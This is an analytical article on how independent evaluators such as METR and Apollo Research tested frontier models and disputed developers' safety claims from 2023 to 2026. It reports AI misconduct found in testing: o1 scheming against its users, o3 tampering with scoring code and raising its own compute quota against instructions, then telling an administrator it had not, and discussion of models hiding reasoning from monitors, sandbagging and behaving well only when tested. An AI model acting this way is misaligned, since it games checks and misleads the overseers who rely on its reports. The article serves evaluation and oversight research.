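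METR also sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It lists these omissions among the effects of its need for good relationships, which suggests that it might otherwise have kept some of the claims. METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it didn't, the report would lean towards the companies even though each cut was defensible.

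The third admission, that METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, may matter most to readers. Its progress report describes the monitoring systems it studied as "of variable quality", and a customer or regulator would want to know whose was worst. But a company that expected to rank last could withdraw silently, which would put another company last and give it the same reason to leave. METR may have had to choose between comparing the companies and keeping them in the report.

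METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures, and nothing in its account suggests that any of them is false. The pressures seem to have affected the report's emphasis and completeness more than its conclusions. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR deserves credit for disclosing the evidence that supports this comment. Other evaluators presumably face similar pressures, but few have described them so frankly.

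### An illustrative model of the cost of dissent

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how an honest evaluator could end up withholding a disagreement.

Let *v* be the value to the evaluator of one year's access to a developer. Publishing a disagreement raises by *q* the chance that the developer will permanently end access, starting next year. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, converts next year's value into today's. If *δ* = 0.8, something worth 1 next year is worth 0.8 now, and something worth 1 the year after is worth 0.64.

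An evaluator that loses access loses *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1−*δ*). Multiplying by the added chance of losing it gives the expected cost of dissent:

**cost = *q* · *δv*/(1−*δ*)**

With *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.8, an evaluator that permanently loses access loses 0.8/0.2 = 4, the value of four years' access. If *q* = 0.25, the expected loss from dissent is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the evaluator will withhold any disclosure that it values at less than one year's access.

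This evaluator may stay quiet even if it cares only about warning the public. In that case, *v* is the value of the warnings it could give next year, and it stays quiet now so that it can give them. That reasoning can be correct in a single case and still go badly wrong if the evaluator repeats it every year, because it will face the same tradeoff next year.

The result also depends heavily on how long the evaluator expects the relationship to last. If *δ* is 0.9, the loss from the same disagreement is 2.25. If *δ* is 0.5, perhaps because the evaluator doubts that the developer will renew its access anyway, the loss falls to 0.25. Serious findings can be important enough to justify any of these losses. Minor criticisms, such as a badly designed test or a missing document, mostly aren't, unless the evaluator saves them up and publishes them together.

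### What would change the result

**Several client companies.** Having several clients protects an evaluator only to the extent that the others don't also react when it disagrees with one of them. Suppose the evaluator gets the same total value from four developers, each supplying a quarter. If a disagreement with one puts only that relationship at risk, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.25. But the other three will notice the disagreement. If each of them becomes 5 percentage points more likely to end access, the expected loss rises to 0.4, and if they all react as strongly as the developer under criticism, it returns to 1.

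**A reputation for candour.** Readers have more reason to believe an evaluator's reassurances if it has disagreed with a developer before. If dissent made the evaluator's work worth 0.1 more each year, starting next year, whether or not it kept its access, that gain would be worth 0.4 today and the net cost of dissenting would fall to 0.6. Developers that want credible endorsements also have a reason to tolerate some criticism, since an endorsement from an evaluator that never objects isn't worth much to them.

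A developer that has publicly promised access will find it embarrassing to withdraw it after a critical report. If the promise cuts *q* from 0.25 to 0.05, the evaluator loses only 0.2 by dissenting. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. But he promised it to a team of third-party evaluators "such as METR", so Anthropic could replace METR with a more agreeable evaluator without breaking the promise.

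A silent exit has the opposite effect, because the developer can leave without embarrassment. If that doubled *q* to 0.5, the evaluator's loss from dissenting would double to 2.

An evaluator can also reduce its dependence on private access by using good tests that it can run on released models. It then has less to lose when a developer shuts it out. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

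Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of *q*, and it may be lower than the illustration assumes. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR far deeper access. This is a single case at a company with good reasons to look open, but it counts against the idea that any public criticism ends the relationship. The model also leaves out milder penalties, such as slower replies or fewer documents, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

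### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

In his essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges responded that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that others questioned the independence of evaluators across the field as both Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with them.

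Gyges's most serious objection is to the personal ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports, and Gyges relies on one of those disclosures. A disclosure gives readers reason to be wary but doesn't help them judge how wary to be. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap compared with METR's budget and would help settle the matter. Such a review would also fit the ambitions of other evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that the field should model itself on larger,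 well-established industries.

The financial objection has two parts. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and Gyges estimates these are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits. Coefficient's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

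Gyges has a point about tokens, and METR itself calls the free supply significant. The RAND argument is weaker because it depends on an unproven understanding between two other organisations. METR has many other supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes's post had allowed for them, provided that none came from senior decision-makers and that they made up less than half of METR's funding, so the rule seems to have become stricter.

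Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. This difference in size limits how much METR can examine but doesn't make METR less willing to report what it finds.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's staff know it. Gyges argues that Anthropic could instead have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight. The October terms, announced a month after Gyges wrote, removed Anthropic's veto over what METR publishes, but the announcement gives METR no right to continued access.

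METR's best reply is its record of published disagreements with Anthropic, discussed below. Those disagreements show that METR will criticise a company it depends on, but they don't give it the power to make the company act on the criticism. Gyges is right that this role is much weaker than a bank supervisor's. It can still be useful, as long as METR keeps publishing findings that Anthropic doesn't welcome.

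## What evaluators disclosed about model releases from 2023 to 2025

Most of METR's published disagreements with Anthropic date from 2026. From 2023 to 2025, evaluators published a good deal about the models they tested, often on the day of release. They usually disclosed how little they had been able to check, but they hardly ever wrote that a developer had reached the wrong conclusion.

### GPT-4 and the first pilots

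OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude (Willison, 2023). ARC Evals, then a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had tested whether early versions of both companies' models could gather resources and copy themselves without human help. It preliminarily concluded that they could not.

OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests and their limits in the model's system card. ARC had tried several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). It never had the version OpenAI released, which was better in ways that mattered for the test, such as handling longer texts. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

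ARC Evals gave its own account three days later in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), which did not contradict OpenAI. The team left ARC and renamed itself METR that December, and the post is now listed as METR's.

In May 2024, METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct some people's impression that it was an auditor. METR wrote that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and "we didn't have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the companies. METR also said that nobody had formally expected the results to inform release decisions, and that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

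METR was partly responding to a belief that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw anything really worrying. Anyone reassured by its silence since March 2023 had wrongly assumed that it had a duty to speak up.

### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card in August. METR and Apollo Research tested the model after people had begun using it. METR ran it as a simple agent on 77 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compared its performance with that of people working under various time limits. Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and about the beliefs of others, as a scheming model would need to. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about beliefs but poor at using such reasoning when it had to act. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic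 scheming.

Tests that start after a release can't inform the decision to release, but they leave the evaluator freer to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that independent tests of its released models don't need the company's approval.

METR published a report on o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". This makes the comparison much less reassuring, because a developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit on what the model can do.

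Apollo's report on the full o1 model followed in December and was less flattering. In some of the tests, which gave o1 a goal and pushed it to pursue that goal, the model schemed against the people it was supposed to be working for. OpenAI reviewed the report before Apollo published it and has since cited it as an example of work published after such a review. OpenAI's approval right evidently didn't prevent the publication of this embarrassing result. But the report didn't contradict any claim by OpenAI, which had not said that o1 was incapable of scheming and which described Apollo's findings in its own system card.

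### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that it had paid mathematicians to write. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch disclosed only around then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

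Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that OpenAI was funding the work. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the company. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing who the funder was or that OpenAI had access to much, but not all, of the dataset.

In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, conceded that the group had made a mistake by not being more transparent. He wrote that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors as early as possible. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of problems OpenAI could not see, to check the company's scores.

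None of this shows that o3's score was wrong, but people who read that the score came from an independent test had little chance of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. A mathematician who objected to working for OpenAI had no chance to refuse. The agreement hid the relationship between Epoch and OpenAI, whereas the agreements in the other cases here limited what an evaluator could publish about a model. Readers needed to know about that relationship to decide how far to trust anything Epoch published on OpenAI's models.

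### o3 and the fifteen days

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and METR published its evaluation results the same day. METR said it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model, and it expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. Press reports that month described hurried safety testing at OpenAI, which denied that it was compromising on safety.

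In the o3 system card, OpenAI summarized METR's report and stated that METR's work lasted 15 days, but did not mention METR's complaint. METR had used earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI had given it a subset of OpenAI's internal results to help METR interpret its own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators such summaries before release but has the final say on what goes into a system card. It also reported that its longest continuous period of outside access was between two and three weeks, so METR may have had about as long as any other evaluator.

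OpenAI's summary did include some of METR's concerning findings. It reported that o3 was more capable than past trends had predicted and tried to cheat in roughly 1% of task attempts. o3 successfully tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs of one task, which involved speeding up an operation on a graphics chip. OpenAI also passed on METR's warning that testing a fully trained model supports only limited assurances about safety.

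The same card included Apollo's finding that a model with 100 computing credits raised its quota to 500 despite an instruction not to change it. The model then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

METR and Apollo both agreed with OpenAI that o3 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR's complaint about time was a reason to trust its agreement less, but it was not a disagreement with that conclusion.

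### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage, in case its own assessment had blind spots. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot after finding how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic disclosed this advice in its *System Card* (2025), published with the finished model on 22 May, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days later.

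Anthropic did not release that snapshot. It attributed much of the behaviour to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and reported that later training had largely fixed the problem. Apollo and Anthropic may therefore have no longer disagreed by the time of the release. But Anthropic didn't bring Apollo back to test the final model, so readers mostly had to rely on Anthropic's claim that it was better than the snapshot Apollo had tested.

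Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice, which it could probably have left out because the snapshot was never going to be released. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had both faced criticism in recent months for late or missing system cards.

Confidentiality also limited what Apollo could tell other evaluators. When METR reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments that summer, it received permission to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen in the snapshot. Without that permission, METR might have judged the model's risks without hearing that Apollo had advised against deploying an earlier version.

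### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. According to the OpenAI system card, the company shared all the key background information METR requested. Some of this information came through an assurance checklist, a set of statements that METR asked OpenAI to confirm because METR could not test them itself. For example, OpenAI stated that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

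METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities, or to survive and spread on its own. It estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

METR published its report on GPT-5 alongside the model and stated several limits. GPT-5 sometimes detected that it was being tested, and once correctly identified the exact METR task. METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures, so a capable enough model could have faked its results, though METR thought this was well beyond current models. It also noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. According to Sato, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the release.

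METR attached a note about OpenAI's review of the text, as it did in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and later for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the November note, METR called OpenAI's review "very reasonable" and the pilot "an excellent step forward". METR may well have meant both, but readers can't give the praise much weight because OpenAI had to approve the text.

The Codex-Max evaluation was more hurried. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second checkpoint was final, but warned the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on 14 November. It collected all the published results after the warning, except those it identified as coming from an early checkpoint. METR included this timeline in an appendix and did not complain about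 it.

METR again judged the risk low. It relied on unverified statements from OpenAI, which it assumed were true. It also forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, and based the upper limit partly on confidential information. It did not assess the risk of a model sabotaging work inside OpenAI, although it had covered that risk for GPT-5. METR explained that a convincing assessment of sabotage might need much deeper cooperation from the developer.

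### The gpt-oss review

METR published its summary of the gpt-oss review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the model. By then OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss, because anyone could already have downloaded the weights. The outside reviewers had given OpenAI their advice before the release, when it could still affect the decision, but the public could not read METR's account until afterward.

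OpenAI required the review's recommendations to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-funded users, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and released the result for others to build on.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In one of the six, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for when a model has reached "High" capability, a danger level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's safety case for releasing gpt-oss depended on showing that a malicious user could not train the model to that level. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. METR therefore thought the remaining test, on finding errors in laboratory protocols, might be especially important in deciding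 whether a model counted as High.

OpenAI replied that it reaches these decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI had published its paper on the experiments, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR (2025) classed the recommendation as only partially addressed. OpenAI had counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight, probably because of this recommendation.

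When OpenAI reviewed METR's text, it asked for one material change. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up on the request for criteria. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. The comparison concerned the only urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished. That may be a coincidence, since a company could reasonably want to keep any draft private, but readers lost one way to see what OpenAI had changed after METR's criticism.

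METR objected that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss without knowing where the High level was. It did not write that gpt-oss could reach that level. The objection comes closer to dissent than a general statement of limits, because METR identified information that OpenAI had and chose not to disclose.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

Five days later Anthropic published a report on whether its models might sabotage the people using them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4, which had been public for five months. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

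METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the most detailed disagreement published from 2023 to 2025. METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of Anthropic's reasons for thinking so.

The main dispute was about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. A model with dangerous goals would have had to plan how to hide them without writing the plan down, so it would probably have revealed them at some point. METR replied that hiding a goal might not be a complex task. Training could have taught the model never to write such thoughts down, in which case it would hide them by something like instinct, without a plan.

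METR applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's alignment tests. Opus 4 might recognise tests and behave well in them but differently elsewhere, without any sign of this in its written reasoning. METR wrote that Anthropic overstated how confidently it could rule this out. This counts as public dissent in the sense used here because it disputes a supporting conclusion. METR still thought the problem unlikely to create significant risk, because of the model's limited capabilities and experience with its predecessors.

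METR and Anthropic had a smaller disagreement about sandbagging. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by seeming weak, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to cause harm. METR thought such a model might accept having fewer chances for a while, to avoid detection or wait for a better opportunity.

METR's questions also exposed a factual mistake. Anthropic first told METR, through an assurance checklist, that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide the reasoning that monitors look for. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, so a company can evidently give a wrong assurance in good faith. METR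 had relied on a similar assurance from OpenAI for GPT-5, and later did so again for Codex-Max.

METR tried to verify Anthropic's answers to the checklist by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, which METR was not able to publish.

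The published review also understates how much the two organisations disagreed. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the final version. Anthropic dealt with many of METR's points during about two months of private discussion, though some of the issues in the final version were new.

Anthropic could review METR's text before publication but made no changes. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's report, and METR found them reasonable. METR had recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted material about differences between its models, and Anthropic did so.

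### Why contradiction was rare

No evaluator in these cases publicly disputed a developer's overall conclusion about the safety of a released model. The simplest explanation is that the evaluators agreed. The models of 2025 could handle software tasks of a few hours at best, and METR thought loss of control would require much more than that. Evaluators who believed this would have published much the same reports even if developers had no power over the text.

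Evaluators with weak evidence would also have written reports like these. An evaluator with 15 days and an early checkpoint may be unable to show that a developer is wrong, and will describe the limits of its work instead. METR could not establish an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities, so it could hardly have proved the model either dangerous or safe.

The third explanation is that evaluators were constrained, because OpenAI had the right to approve several of these reports and evaluators wanted to be invited back. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions about GPT-5, gpt-oss or Codex-Max, but that statement does not cover any reports a developer blocked or criticisms an evaluator never wrote down.

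METR disagreed more openly in the pilot sabotage review than anywhere else, but several things had changed since the earlier reports. METR had much better evidence, including unredacted documents and written answers from staff. Anthropic had invited public criticism and had more or less promised to leave METR's conclusions alone. It had also set out its argument claim by claim, which gave METR more to disagree with than a system card does. Each of these changes could explain the extra dissent, and one case can't show how much each contributed.

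The sample also leaves out developers that denied evaluators access. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI reported that it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. Evaluators who are denied access can publicly contradict a company only if they test its models after release.

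| Model or benchmark | Who published, and when | Time after release | Main limits stated | Did the evaluator contradict the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 14 March 2023; ARC Evals, 17 March 2023 | Same day; three days | No fine-tuning and no access to the final version | No |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, August 2024 | About three months | Testing followed release; METR used a simple agent | No |
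| o1-preview | METR, September 2024 | Same month | No confident upper bound on capabilities | No |
| o1 | Apollo Research, December 2024 | Within days | Tests pushed the model to pursue a goal | No, though the findings were unflattering |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, December 2024 and January 2025 | About six weeks after the benchmark's release | Contract had barred disclosure of OpenAI's funding and data access | No; the disclosure concerned funding |
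| o3 | METR, 16 April 2025 | Same day | Short testing time; earlier checkpoints | No |
| Claude Opus 4, early snapshot | Anthropic, 22 May 2025 | Same day as the final model | Apollo tested only the snapshot | Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, which Anthropic did not release |
| GPT-5 | METR, 7 August 2025 | Same day | OpenAI reviewed the text; any warning would have come late | No |
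| gpt-oss | METR, 23 October 2025 | Eleven weeks | Narrow scope; OpenAI approved the text and had one passage removed | Partly: METR objected to undisclosed risk thresholds |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR, 28 October 2025 | Five months; twelve weeks | Checklist answers unpublished; only one staff interview | On supporting arguments, but not on the overall conclusion |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, November 2025 | Same month | Unverified assurances; OpenAI approved the text | No |

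## METR's published disagreements with Anthropic in 2026

Between March and November 2026, METR published five reviews or assessments of Anthropic's safety claims. As in the 2025 pilot, it mostly accepted the company's overall rating of catastrophic risk but disputed the reasoning behind it. By November it was also questioning Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

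### Two reviews of one sabotage report

On 12 March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed several of the supporting claims. It also disputed the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which is a search for signs that a model has goals nobody intended. Sensitivity is the chance that the assessment would detect such goals if the model had them.

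A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the assessment is more sensitive. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and an assessment that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the assessment would catch 90% of such models, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would catch only half, the chance is still about 5%. The overall risk can be very low in both cases, because a model with bad goals would still have to get past the company's security and monitoring safeguards. Anthropic's argument also relied on those safeguards, so METR could doubt the assessment and still accept the conclusion.

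METR worked from an unredacted copy of the report. The public version omitted five passages, so readers could see most of the text METR was criticizing. METR also used its own measurements of the length of task Opus 4.6 could complete, and preliminary results from tests it had not yet released.

METR published two versions of this review because Anthropic's report changed while METR was working on it. The first version covers the report dated 11 February. The second covers a revised document that Anthropic sent METR on 3 March. METR expected the public report to eventually resemble this document in content, though not necessarily in wording. Each version has an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two.

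METR's published disagreements in 2026 were an improvement on the 2025 pilot because they showed readers what METR thought of Anthropic's original text. In 2025, readers saw only a list of the issues that remained after two months of private discussion. When a developer corrects a report during a review, the reviewer gets the change it wanted, but the public may never learn that the original needed correcting.

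### The May review of automated research

On 8 May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, both on the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report. This time it told readers to prefer the original, because that version covered the report as METR had first received it.

METR was more critical than it had been in March. It wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR thought Anthropic's survey of 16 staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options, and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

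The sample size alone was a serious problem. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no to a question, the result would have been statistically compatible with about one in six of its research staff saying yes. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a no.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument itself. Anthropic had asked whether its models could replace researchers, but AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do the whole job, and that could be dangerous too. METR spent the autumn investigating this possibility.

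METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in a key field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but it hadn't shown this when it released the model. A lack of public reports also wouldn't be reassuring about a model that a company kept for itself, since the public couldn't use it.

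In its update, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so the May review provides less information than the March one about whether the secrecy was justified.

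### The October review

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

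METR's review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find weak steps in its argument, but they are unlikely to discover facts the developer left out. Anthropic had also just raised its own risk rating, so it had less to fear from a critical review than a company defending a reassuring rating. For both reasons, its restraint here is weak evidence of how it would treat a more damaging review.

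METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, so neither dealt with the section on chemical and biological weapons. In that section, Anthropic revealed that for eleven months it had not run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors, which The Next Web thought was the most serious disclosure in the report.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

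On 5 November, METR published its two largest pieces of work on Anthropic, a review of the automated research section of the August risk report and an independent assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In the review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

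The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, and concerns what the company calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
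2. The doubling is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

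The public wording accurately reported the central estimate but poorly summarized what Anthropic believed. If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is nearly half. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but not enough for a reader to expect a flat "not yet". Someone who read only the public report could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the true figure might already exceed 2.

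METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). This is a fairly clear case of public dissent, because METR had compared both versions of the report and told the public that the one they had been given was misleading. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review and could presumably have tried to remove the comparison, but it let METR publish it.

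The correction came twelve weeks after the risk report was published and sixteen weeks after the date of the models the report described. That is quick compared with the earlier cases, but slow if research really is moving twice as fast as before. By then Anthropic had also changed its position, telling investors in the filing for its stock market listing, published that same week, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

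### How METR measured the acceleration

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, and they held about 15 interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic shared records on computing power, training, headcount and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

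The main evidence METR could publish is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

**acceleration = rate of increase since October 2025 ÷ earlier rate of increase**

The estimate was 1.9 times the old pace of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it would in about 23 months at the old pace. The interval gives a range of 18 to 34 months.

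That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR estimated an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would leave the 1.9 estimate largely unchanged.

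The internal models substantially affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. METR could place them on the timeline by the date most Anthropic employees gained access to each one, which no outsider could have done without the company's help.

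Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. They based this judgement on the redacted evidence as well as the index, so readers can't reproduce it from the index alone.

METR also examined what caused the acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the cause. One researcher said AI had made it practical to try experiments people used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

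### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Cotra concluded from METR's report and the scaling policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was again writing for herself, not METR, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Her claim is stronger than METR's "plausible", and what METR measured differs in some ways from what the policy requires.

One difference is that the policy compares current progress with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to it, whereas METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. If Anthropic's best sustained rate had been 20% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's.

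The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

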